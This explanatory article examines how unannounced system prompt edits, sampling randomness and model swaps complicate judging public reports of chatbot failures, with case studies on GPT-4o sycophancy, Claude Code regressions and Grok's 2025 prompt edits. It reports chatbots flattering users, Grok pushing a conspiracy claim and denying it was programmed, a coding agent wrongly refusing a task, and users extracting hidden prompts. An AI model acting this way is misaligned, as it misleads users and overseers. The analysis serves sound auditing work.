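# Hidden system prompt changes and the reliability of chatbot failure reports

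## What a system prompt is and what a failure report leaves out

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a chatbot's operator places before the user's messages. The user normally does not see it. It typically gives the chatbot a name and a manner, lists requests it should decline, and supplies facts about the operator's products. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all use one. The operator can rewrite the prompt within minutes and need not tell anyone.

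A failure report is a public claim that a chatbot gave a bad answer, usually posted with a screenshot or transcript. Other people often type the same question and get a sensible reply. The report may be false, or the failure may be real but rare. The operator may also have changed the system prompt between the two attempts, in which case both sides accurately described what they saw. Judging which explanation is right requires some knowledge of what goes into a reply, most of which never appears on the screen.

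### From question to reply

A chatbot is built around a language model, a very large set of numbers (the weights) that the developer fixes in training. One fixed set of weights is a model snapshot. Given some text, the snapshot assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The snapshot keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. If a chatbot correctly states today's date or a user's job, other software has put that information into the text.

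The system prompt usually comes at or near the start of that text. Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts* says that the web, desktop and mobile apps for its chatbot Claude start every conversation with one, partly to supply current information and partly to encourage certain behaviour.

The system prompt also includes tool descriptions. A tool is a program outside the model, such as a web search, which the model can call by writing a request in a fixed format. The service has to describe each tool because the model has no other source of information about it. Anthropic's *Define tools* gives the template for requests from developers. The template starts with a sentence announcing that tools are available, followed by formatting instructions, the tool definitions, the developer's own system prompt, and the tool settings. When a developer switches on even one tool, the model therefore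 receives much more text than the developer's own system prompt.

The order seems to be different in the Claude app. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that Claude Fable 5.1 was following rules that did not appear in its published prompt, and asked it where they came from. He reports in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026) that the chatbot said further blocks follow the core prompt, covering memory, past chats, web search and file creation, depending on which features are on in that session. A chatbot's account of its own input is weak evidence by itself, but this one fits Anthropic's statement that chats with web search use other versions of the prompt.

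The model also receives the date and details about the user. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of the page with that model's prompt, contains a slot that software fills with the current date and time, so the prompt changes from day to day even if nobody edits it. Users can add standing preferences about tone and format. Many apps also have a memory, which sends the model notes from earlier chats along with the new question. Anthropic's *Release notes* for August 2026 describe Claude's memory as a list in the settings, where users can edit or delete any item. It is on by default for the Free, Pro and Max plans and off by default for organisations. Two people who type the same words into the same app on the same afternoon are therefore unlikely to send the model the same text.

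The input also includes the user's message, the only part that the user controls fully, or nearly so. In long conversations, Anthropic may append a reminder to it to help the model keep to its instructions. If the model calls a search tool, the results are added as more text, which depends on what was on the web at that moment.

All of this goes to a model snapshot, and the product name on the screen does not establish which one. According to the Opus 5 prompt, a user may have selected Claude Fable 5 and received an answer from Opus 5, because safeguards redirect queries on some topics. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. Providers generally do not reveal the exact snapshot behind a reply, so when Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) audited ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*,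 they had to match each app to the closest model name they could find.

| What goes into a reply | Who supplies it | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Operator | Normally nothing |
| Tool descriptions | Operator | At most a list of features to switch on or off |
| Date | Operator's software | Nothing of the wording |
| Preferences | User | The user's own text |
| Memory | Operator's software, from earlier chats | Often a list on a settings page |
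| Search results | Search tool | Usually some links |
| Question | User | All of it, except what the operator appends |
| Model snapshot | Operator | A product name |
| Sampling | Operator's software | Nothing |

The running prompt is the system prompt the service used for a given reply, with the date filled in and every extra block attached. It can differ from any text the company has published.

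### Why two runs can differ

The last step in the table, sampling, turns probabilities into words. The software picks one token at random, with more probable tokens picked more often, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next set of probabilities. One unusual pick early in a reply can change everything that follows. Sampling alone can therefore explain why the same question, under the same prompt, gets a good answer once and a bad one a minute later.

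Developers can reduce the randomness of some models through a setting called temperature. Outputs can vary even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most likely token and every run should in theory be identical. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation to the arithmetic. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, a computer may return 0 for (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> but 0.1 for 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>). A server processes many people's requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds. The number of people using the service can therefore slightly change the calculations behind a user's reply, and when two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can decide which one is chosen. Thinking Machines sent 1,000 identical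 requests to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature 0 and got 80 different outputs, which were identical for the first 102 tokens.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports similar effects from changes in the number and version of the processors. The effects were largest in reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, so a small early difference has more room to grow. Outsiders also can't always set the temperature to 0. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting.

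We can therefore learn very little from a single failed attempt to repeat a bad answer. If a failure occurs in one out of 50 conversations, someone who tries ten times has a 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 82%, chance of missing it, even if the system hasn't changed.

### Why operators edit the prompt

An operator who dislikes what a chatbot is doing can change the model's weights, which requires more training, or edit its system prompt. According to Anthropic's prompting guide for developers, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on new examples) can take hours or days and requires high-end processors, while a new prompt requires only text and shows results almost at once. The operator can also easily undo an edit by restoring the old wording. When xAI's Grok misbehaved in May 2025, Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta suspected a prompt change, in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok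 Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?*, partly because a subtler change to the weights would have taken much more time.

OpenAI's handling of a bad update in April 2025 illustrates the difference in speed between changing a system prompt and replacing a model. On Friday 25 April, the company finished rolling out a markedly sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. By Sunday the problem was clear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff changed the system prompt late that night to limit the harm quickly. They began restoring the previous model on Monday, which took around 24 hours. Between Saturday and Tuesday, ChatGPT therefore served at least three combinations of weights and prompt under the name "GPT-4o".

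Because every new conversation starts with the system prompt, a mistake in an edit can reach the whole service at once. In Marketplace's *Small tweaks to AI prompts can have significant impacts on output* (2025), Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate at Princeton, warned that small tweaks often have big and unpredictable effects, and said developers should test every prompt change before releasing it.

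### One paragraph in the Claude Opus 5 prompt

A harmless case shows how much a few lines in a system prompt can matter. Claude Opus 5's reliable knowledge runs through May 2026. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and on 12 June it suspended access to both to comply with US export controls. The Department of Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported the return of Fable 5 the same day.

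Opus 5 could not have learned any of this in training, so Anthropic wrote it into the system prompt. The first published version, dated 24 July 2026, includes a paragraph that gives the dates and tells the model to confirm the suspension if someone asks. It also states that the model knows of these events only from this notice. Willison (2026) quoted the paragraph on 9 August and commented that it keeps Claude from giving incorrect answers on the subject. The paragraph was still in the prompt on 9 November.

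Suppose someone asks Opus 5, with web search off, whether Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 in June. With the paragraph in place, the model should say yes and give the dates. If only that paragraph is removed, another passage of the prompt applies, under which the model should neither confirm nor deny claims about events after May 2026 that it cannot check, so it should answer that it does not know. With no system prompt, the model might deny that a product called Fable 5 exists. These are inferences from the wording of the prompt, not the results of recorded runs. The weights are the same in all three cases. A user who posted a screenshot of the denial would be telling the truth, but readers who checked it in the Claude app would have good reason to doubt it.

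### App and API

The version with no system prompt is easy to get because companies offer their models through an API as well as an app. The app is the chatbot that the public uses, and the API is the interface through which developers send requests to a model from their own software. Anthropic's prompt updates do not apply to its API, so a developer who calls Opus 5 there does not get the paragraph about the suspension unless the developer adds it. Wang and colleagues therefore use "models" for what the API offers and "systems" for the finished products built on them.

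The API lets anyone checking a failure report write the system prompt and repeat a question hundreds of times cheaply, but the operator sometimes adds its own text there too. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API, without supplying a system prompt, and got the right answer. When he added an instruction to speak French, the model gave the right date in French. It could not have learned that date in training, so OpenAI must have been inserting it.

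*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared the app and the API over whole conversations and found that ChatGPT-4o referred people to help 40 times as often in the app. Somebody who tested only the API would have greatly underestimated how often ordinary users were referred to help. For ChatGPT-5 the gap was smaller and the app did worse than the API, so no fixed correction could turn API results into app results. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gap came from the system prompt. Wang and colleagues list other possible causes that a tester has to control for, including the routing of requests to different model variants, personalisation, tools, and model updates between tests.

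### What a screenshot shows

A typical screenshot shows a question, the reply, and perhaps a product name and a date. It does not show the system prompt in use, which the reporter has not seen either. It also omits the model snapshot, which tools were on, and what they returned. It may leave out earlier turns of the conversation, or a setting that caused the reply, such as the reporter's own preference for insulting answers. Nor does it show the number of attempts, so readers cannot tell whether a bad reply came from a single attempt or was the only one in 200.

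Formal reporting channels do only somewhat better. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers told the researchers that to fix a problem they need to know the model, its version, the access channel (website, API or another company's product) and the user's location, which matters for local law. Most forms asked only for the model's name or left the other details to an open text box. Many reports never reach a form because people post them on social media instead.

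A reader of a failure report may want to reproduce the failure or to attribute it. Reproducing it means getting the same failure again, at a similar rate, under the reported conditions. Attributing it means identifying which part of the system caused it, whether the prompt, the model, the search results or other code. Either is possible without the other. A thousand people might get the same offensive answer from an app on the same day without any of them being able to tell what caused it. The cause could be training data, reinforcement learning (training on feedback about which answers are good) or the system prompt, which Marketplace lists as separate influences on how a chatbot misbehaves. A company that keeps logs might trace a failure to a prompt edit it has since withdrawn, when outsiders can no longer reproduce the failure.

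To find out which part of a system caused a failure, a tester has to change one part and keep the others the same. For the Opus 5 example, a tester could turn search off, send the question through the API 100 times with the published prompt and 100 times with the suspension paragraph removed, and count the wrong or evasive answers in each batch. A large difference would show that the paragraph matters. To say that its absence caused the bad answer in a particular screenshot, the tester would still have to know which prompt was used in that conversation.

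## How an unannounced prompt edit misleads readers of a report

A confound is an unrecorded factor that differs between two observations and could explain why their results differ. When someone posts a chatbot's bad answer and a reader later asks the same question, the system prompt confounds the comparison between the two replies if the operator may have changed it in between, if the change could affect how often the failure appears, and if neither person recorded the prompt behind their own reply. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) questioned chatbots from three companies through their ordinary interfaces for 30 days. The paper lists as a limitation that these interfaces provide no record of the model version, system prompt or tools.

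A prompt edit can change the answer even if it is unrelated to the question. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, an open model that had learned to reject true statements about inventions written in a certain style. The model rejected fewer of them when the researchers put unrelated example exchanges before the question. Even examples of an assistant wrongly rejecting statements made it reject fewer. This is probably because any added text makes the input less like the short questions on which the model learned the habit. A reader who finds no relevant difference between two versions of a prompt therefore can't rule out the edit as the reason the answers differ.

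### Three errors

A reader who overlooks the prompt may reject a true report because the failure no longer appears. The reader may also misjudge whether the model or the prompt caused a failure, or believe that the model has lost a weakness when the operator has only changed an instruction.

Even a company with full access to its own system can have trouble confirming a true report. In March 2026 users began to complain that Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, had got worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes were responsible. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed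 more. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. At first, neither the staff's own use nor the company's tests reproduced the problems.

The prompt line had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found its effect only when it removed lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. It withdrew the line on 20 April. Anyone who tried to confirm an 18 April complaint on 25 April would have been testing a different prompt, and might well have decided that the complaint was wrong.

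Users who concluded that the model itself had become less intelligent were mistaken, since none of the three changes altered its weights. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) warn in *Who Controls the Conversation?* that users may attribute to the model behavior that results from choices in the system prompt. Their example is Anthropic's published prompts, which at first allowed creative writing with sexual or violent themes within limits, but within months prohibited graphic sexual or violent content. A novelist who got a refusal after the change could easily have attributed it to the model's training.

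Observers made the opposite mistake about the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, blaming the system prompt for a fault in the new model. In *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, Willison (2025) compared a leaked copy of the old prompt with the new one. The old prompt told the model to try to match the user's "vibe", and the new one replaced this with an instruction to avoid flattery. The old line looked like the cause, and an OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, had written that the company launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI later confirmed that the line was not the cause, and other observers said it had been there for much longer. The prompt edit was only a stopgap. A prompt edit can therefore reduce a failure that the old prompt did not cause.

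An unannounced prompt edit can also hide a weakness that remains in the model's weights. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had its own system prompt. The company retired that personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. Someone who saw only that drop might have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved. GPT-5.5, which never offered the Nerdy personality, mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI then added an instruction against them to the prompt of Codex, its programming tool, and published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

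When Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 through the API whether 5 + 8 = 13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. They looked for similar failures in Claude models with and without Anthropic's published system prompts. With the prompts, the failures were much rarer and harder to reproduce, but they didn't disappear. A reader who checked only the app, which uses these prompts, could wrongly conclude that the weakness was gone.

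### Other changes between the report and the rerun

A reader may be unable to repeat a failure because the operator edited the prompt, but also because it switched to a new model snapshot. An app often gets both changes at once, which makes their effects hard to separate. An API can help because developers can often request a particular snapshot by name. If a failure disappears from the app but continues at the same rate on the old snapshot in the API, either the app's prompt or its newer snapshot could be the cause. If the failure also disappears from the old snapshot in the API, an edit to the app's prompt cannot be the whole explanation.

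Comparing snapshots requires careful records from before the change. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) ran the same scripted conversations with Grok 3 in early February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. The two releases differed in what they answered and in which users they answered. Grok 3, for example, took a position in at most 8% of its replies to the first test question. The comparison was possible only because the earlier scripts and conversations had been saved, and it could not show whether xAI had intended the change.

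A model's behaviour can change even when the snapshot stays the same. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked one GPT-4o snapshot whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, a thought experiment about sacrificing one person to save five. The requests included no developer system prompt. On 5 March 2026, 30% of 1,000 replies were yes, but on 14 March, only 14% of 100 replies to the same wording were. If the rate were still 30%, a count that low would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or other software around the model. OpenAI's API returns a code, the system fingerprint, that identifies the configuration behind each reply, but Himmelreich had not recorded it.

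Search results are easier to rule out as a cause, because a failure that still appears with search turned off doesn't depend on them. They are also less likely to explain a change in answers about older events. Vasilyev asked chatbots to judge presidential actions that were months or years old, and argues that one more day of news could hardly change the answers.

Memory, unlike an edit to the main prompt, affects only one person's replies. OpenAI said that user memory sometimes worsened GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025, although it had no evidence of a general increase. Someone with a long chat history could therefore have seen more flattery than a reader who checked their report from a new account, even on the same day with the same prompt and model. Vasilyev used a new temporary chat for every run to avoid this.

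The reader also has to repeat the question exactly. Murray and colleagues asked Haiku 4.5 many versions of one sum, 20 times each. It wrongly said no to "Is 2+5=7?" every time but never to "2+5=7?". A reader who drops one word may conclude that a failure has been fixed when it is still as common as before.

The date in the running prompt can also affect the reply. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models the same test questions under every date in 2024 and kept everything else fixed. Accuracy on the best and worst dates differed by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on mathematics. No date was consistently better. For one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, changing the date caused as much variation in accuracy as rewording the system prompt. A difference of a few points between two days is therefore poor evidence of an edit.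 A failure that falls from 30% of conversations to 1% would be much harder to explain by the date.

Chance and scoring add further variation. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often GPT-5.5 avoided deceiving a simulated user. Repeated runs with no deliberate changes gave rates from 82% to 87%. Changing only the model that judged the same transcripts moved the rate from 80% to 95%. Two people can therefore disagree about whether a failure has become rarer because they score it differently.

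Vasilyev's 30 days show how hard these explanations are to separate in practice. Each chatbot scored the presidential actions on a scale from −5 to +5, twice in immediate succession, and the two scores differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average. Three larger changes stood out against this variation:

- Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026 as the end of its knowledge. On six days it said August 2026, and on those days its comments were about 16% longer.
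- Mistral's chatbot became less confident and wrote comments three to four times as long after the company moved Vasilyev's account to a new interface.
- Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral scores on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and then went back to normal.

Anthropic's published prompt for Opus 5 shows no edit during the experiment. Vasilyev could date all three changes but could not determine which component caused any of them. Statistical tests can show that a service has changed, but finding out what changed is harder.

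### What twenty clean reruns show

An example with invented numbers shows how much a possible edit matters. Suppose a failure appears in 30% of conversations under the old prompt and 1% under the new one, and a user reports it. If the report is true, the chatbot was failing 30% of the time when the user saw the bad answer. If the report is false, the rate was 1% all along, and the user faked the screenshot or left out something that produced the reply. A reader asks the same question 20 times and never sees the failure.

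If the report is true and the old prompt is still in use, the chance of 20 runs without a failure is 0.7<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.08%. Under the new prompt, it is 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 82%. If the report is false, the chance is also about 82% under either prompt.

Suppose the reader initially thought the report as likely to be true as false. Bayes' rule then compares how well each possibility predicted the 20 clean runs. If the operator could not have edited the prompt, the probability that the report is true becomes

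0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.82) ≈ 0.001,

or about 0.1%. The reader would be right to dismiss it.

Now suppose that an edit was as likely as not. A true report then predicts 20 clean runs with a probability of 0.5 × 0.0008 + 0.5 × 0.82, or about 0.41. The probability that the report is true becomes

0.41 / (0.41 + 0.82) ≈ 0.33,

or about 33%. The same 20 runs now leave the report quite plausible. Before the test there were four equally likely cases, because the report could be true or false and the operator could have edited the prompt or not. The clean runs practically eliminate the case of a true report with no edit. The other three remain about equally likely, and the report is true in one of them.

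| Chance of an edit, if the report is true | Probability that the report is true after 20 clean reruns |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 100% | 50% |

More reruns would hardly help. If there is an even chance that the operator edited the prompt, five reruns without the failure lower the probability that the report is correct to 37%, and 200 would lower it only to 33%. If the prompt has changed, every rerun tests the new prompt. The reader would learn more by finding out whether the operator edited it.

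The calculation counts only edits that lower the rate of this failure to 1%, which most edits to a long prompt probably would not do. But operators often edit prompts because of failure reports, so the chance of such an edit may be high when a true report has spread widely. The calculation also treats the 20 runs as independent, although runs from one account on one afternoon share a date and perhaps a memory. The result depends on the reader's initial confidence in the report. A reader who starts out 90% confident would end at about 82% if there was an even chance of such an edit, but below 1% if no edit was possible.

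The example also leaves out an honest user who happened to see a failure that occurs 1% of the time. That user's screenshot would be real, and we should still expect 20 clean reruns afterwards. Even when the calculation gives 0.1%, the result is evidence against a common failure but doesn't prove that the user lied.

### Dividing the blame between prompt and model

Suppose next that the operator replaced both the prompt and the model in the same week, and the failure rate fell from 30% to 1%. To find out whether the old prompt or the old model was to blame, a tester needs the failure rate for all four combinations of prompt and model. The rates below are again invented.

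| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 1% |
| New model | 6% | 1% |

In 1,000 conversations, the old model with the old prompt fails 300 times. Changing only the prompt would reduce that to 10 failures, preventing 290. Changing only the model would reduce it to 60, preventing 240. Both sides are therefore partly right. The two reductions add up to 530, more than the 300 failures, because most of the failures needed both the old prompt and the old model, so either change would have prevented them.

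Epidemiologists have long dealt with causes of this kind. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* describes Rothman's model, in which several factors together produce an outcome and removing any one of them prevents it. For example, drinking contaminated water is not enough by itself to cause cholera. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* shows that the shares of a disease attributed to separate causes need not add up to their combined share, and can total more than 100%.

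A claim that the prompt edit was, say, 60% responsible for the drop in failures has no fixed meaning, because the edit's share depends on which change the operator makes first. If the operator changes the prompt first, the edit prevents 290 failures and the new model prevents none. If the operator changes the model first, the new model prevents 240 and the edit prevents the remaining 50.

The table also shows how a prompt edit can make a model look better than it is. The new model still fails 6% of the time under the old prompt. Both models fail 1% of the time under the new prompt, so a user of the app might think the new model doesn't have the weakness. A developer who writes an instruction similar to the one in the old prompt would run into the problem again.

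ChatGPT's goblin mentions are a real example of a behavior to which both the prompt and training contributed. Responses with the Nerdy prompt made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest, so the prompt clearly mattered. But OpenAI also found that training had rewarded creature metaphors, and that the habit had spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt.

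Anthropic tested the prompt line in Claude Code on two models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and found the same 3% drop on both. In this case, it makes sense to blame the line for the drop on that test without specifying the model.

Testers often have only part of such a table. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a test in which reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its API under system prompts xAI had used at different times. By the 11 July 2025 prompt, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right. Answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left, so the prompt did not determine everything. The test shows how the prompts could change the answers of the API model the reporters used, but it can't by itself settle the rival explanations of Grok's failures that month, which involve other parts of the system.

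In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) tried to vary both the model and the instructions for AI coding agents. The study replayed five past failures with and without the rule or software check that the author had added to prevent each one. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent finished four of the five tasks, and in three of those the failure did not occur even without the fix. The newer model may no longer have the weakness, or the reconstructed prompt may have missed something that triggered the original failure. Each condition also had only three runs, and a failure that occurs 30% of the time has a 34% chance of not appearing in three runs.

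In the fifth task, the old instructions had been restored, but the agent read the real date from the computer's clock. As a result, it mistook old deadlines in the files for imminent ones and refused the task under a rule about urgent deadlines.

The four rates are comparable only if the tester uses the same questions, scoring and search results throughout, with no personal memory. The tester also needs enough runs to distinguish 6% from 1%. In 20 runs, a failure with a 6% rate has a 29% chance of never appearing. The old model must also still be available. Himmelreich wanted to repeat an earlier experiment on OpenAI's o1-mini but had to use a later model because OpenAI had retired o1-mini.

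## The Grok failures of February and May 2025

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People can use it as an app or tag it under a post on X, Musk's social network, for a public reply. Grok gave slanted political answers in February 2025 and again in May, and both times xAI blamed an edit to Grok's system prompt that the company had not approved. In February, users published the wording of the edit before xAI confirmed it. In May, xAI confirmed an edit but did not publish its wording, so the second failure is much harder to check.

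### February: sources about Musk and Trump

xAI released Grok 3 in the week of 17 February 2025. Within days, users posted replies in which it named Donald Trump or Musk as deserving the death penalty. xAI quickly added a prompt that stopped Grok from commenting on such cases, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). Users also found that Grok named Musk as the biggest spreader of misinformation.

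On Sunday 23 February, X user Wyatt Walls posted another instruction from Grok's prompt: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." Latin Times (2025) reported that Walls located it in the part of the prompt that returns search results. Czopek (2025) writes in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that users obtained the same wording by asking Grok for its "thought process".

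Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the edit that day. In posts quoted by Nolan (2025) in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, he blamed an employee who had pushed the change without asking anyone for confirmation. He wrote that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk was not involved. xAI removed the instruction once users pointed it out.

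Babuschkin also said the episode showed the value of keeping prompts open. At that time, "open" seems to have meant that users could get Grok to repeat its prompt. The Decoder pointed out that the prompt included an instruction never to display it, which Babuschkin described as a precaution against the text appearing in replies by accident.

Users extracted the wording of this instruction and the company confirmed it, which is about as good as the evidence available to outsiders can get that it was in the running prompt. Its effect on particular answers is less certain. VentureBeat reported that Walls briefly got Grok past the instruction and received a reply accusing both men of spreading wild claims. On the same Sunday, AI expert Linus Ekenstam asked on X who the biggest disinformation spreader was, and Grok answered "Elon Musk". TheWrap's *Grok Walks Back Talk That Elon Musk Is No. 1 Misinformation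 Spreader* (2025) reports that the outlet got the same answer on Sunday, but that Grok was giving hedged answers by Monday. Nolan's article, published early on Monday, quotes a reply that Musk amplified disinformation but was "not the top dog".

This order is odd because the instruction should have made Grok hedge while it was in force, but the hedging that TheWrap noticed came after xAI said it had removed the instruction. Perhaps xAI removed it before Ekenstam asked, and something else changed overnight. Or perhaps Sunday's answer did not depend on search results, so the instruction would have had little effect. We can't choose between these explanations because the published replies don't show which prompt Grok was using.

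### May: "white genocide" under unrelated posts

The May failure affected the bot that replies to posts on X.

| Date in May 2025 | Event | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May, about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time | Someone edits the bot's prompt | xAI |
| 14 May, daytime | Grok raises "white genocide" in unrelated replies | Users and reporters |
| 14 May, some hours later | The replies stop and many disappear | Users and reporters |
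| 15 May, morning | Grok denies that anyone programmed it to promote the claim | Reporters |
| 15 May | Grok doubts the Holocaust death toll | Users |
| 15 May, late evening | xAI publishes its explanation | xAI |
| 16 May | Grok attributes the Holocaust answer to the edit | Users |
| 18 May | Grok gives the accepted Holocaust figure | Reporters |

"White genocide" here means the claim that white South African farmers are being killed in an organised campaign. Czopek found no evidence that South Africa had sponsored or organised such killings. The subject was in the news because the United States had just admitted a group of white South Africans as refugees. On 13 May, Musk shared a post claiming that each of the white crosses along a South African road stood for a murdered white farmer. Users asked Grok whether this was true, and it replied that the crosses represented farmers of any race.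 Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* speculates that the edit was a reaction to corrections like this one, but acknowledges there is no proof of Musk's involvement.

The next day, Grok raised the subject in replies to unrelated posts. When a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok gave them and then discussed attacks on white farmers, 404 Media reported. Its answer to a question about another player's pay never mentioned baseball. Grok also raised the subject in response to a picture of a dog and a question about HBO's name changes. Its position varied. It told the podcast there was no conclusive evidence of genocide, but in another reply, which The Daily Beast quotes, it recommended distrust of "mainstream denials".

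Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the New York Times, was the first to document the pattern, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). CNBC then reproduced it from several accounts, in a story that NBC DFW carried as *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'* (2025). CNBC asked Grok, among other things, whether someone had programmed it to discuss "white genocide". That question would bring up the subject under any system prompt, so the replies about baseball and dogs are better evidence of the failure.

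The episode lasted some hours by all accounts, but its exact length is unknown. xAI gave the time of the edit as 3:15 a.m. "PST". California was on daylight time in May, so this was 6:15 a.m. on the east coast if xAI meant local time, as Gizmodo assumed, or 7:15 if it meant standard time. According to CNBC, users noticed the strange replies that afternoon. xAI did not say in its statement when it removed the edit.

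The failure rate is also unknown. NBC News counted more than 20 off-topic posts, according to The Daily Beast, but most of Grok's posts on the subject were gone by Wednesday afternoon. Many replies that afternoon were relevant, according to a CNN report carried by Madison365. A researcher would need both the normal and the off-topic replies to calculate a rate, and many of the off-topic ones were deleted. *Asking Grok* (2026) later assembled a random sample of 169,137 exchanges between users and Grok from 7 March to 28 May 2025, a period that includes the incident. The study left out exchanges whose question or reply it could not retrieve, for example because someone had deleted it. A count of the off-topic replies in that sample would therefore probably be too low.

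### What xAI admitted and promised

xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, and then posted an explanation late on Thursday 15 May. VentureBeat reproduced the text. It blames an "unauthorized modification" to the reply bot's prompt that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI made three promises:

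- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, because the edit had circumvented the existing review process.
- It would set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock and respond to problems that automated systems missed.

Publishing the prompts soon caused a new problem. According to NZCity, developers nearly accepted an outsider's proposed edit that would have restored a "white genocide" instruction. Unexplained changes also continued after publication. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) recorded a large shift in Grok's answers on the web in autumn 2025, without any official documentation of the change.

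Much of the press reported that an employee had made the May edit. Examples include an Associated Press story published by The Star, *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial* (2025), and the headline of The New York Times' *Employee's Change Caused xAI's Chatbot to Veer Into South African Politics* (2025). In its statement, xAI did not name the editor or say that the editor was an employee. Readers could reasonably infer that an employee made the edit from the second promise and from February, when xAI blamed an employee, but this is still an inference unless xAI told reporters more than it published.

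### How strong is the case against the prompt?

Outsiders suspected the system prompt before xAI commented, because the failure began suddenly and affected questions on every subject. Matthew Guzdial, who had pointed to the speed of the change, also told 404 Media that a subtler change to the weights would have affected only relevant questions.

Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also thought a prompt edit was plausible, but he gave 404 Media other possible explanations. xAI might have fine-tuned Grok badly, causing it to apply a newly learned pattern far too widely. Or it might have amplified the concept inside the model, as Anthropic did in 2024 with Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration version that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge when asked unrelated questions. Any of these causes could produce off-topic replies on every subject. The quick recovery is also weaker evidence of a prompt edit than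 it seems, because a company that has kept its old weights can restore them within about a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

xAI's confirmation is what makes the prompt the most likely cause by far. The company could inspect its own prompt, and it had little reason to invent an embarrassing breach of its review process. It did have a reason to call the edit unauthorised. Its statement is therefore better evidence that someone edited the prompt than that nobody in charge had approved the edit.

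xAI appears never to have released the text of the edit. VentureBeat noted at the time that the company had given no technical detail about the change. The prompts that xAI then put on GitHub contain mainly technical instructions and show no sign of political influence, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. They are the prompts without the edit, so running them can't reproduce the failure.

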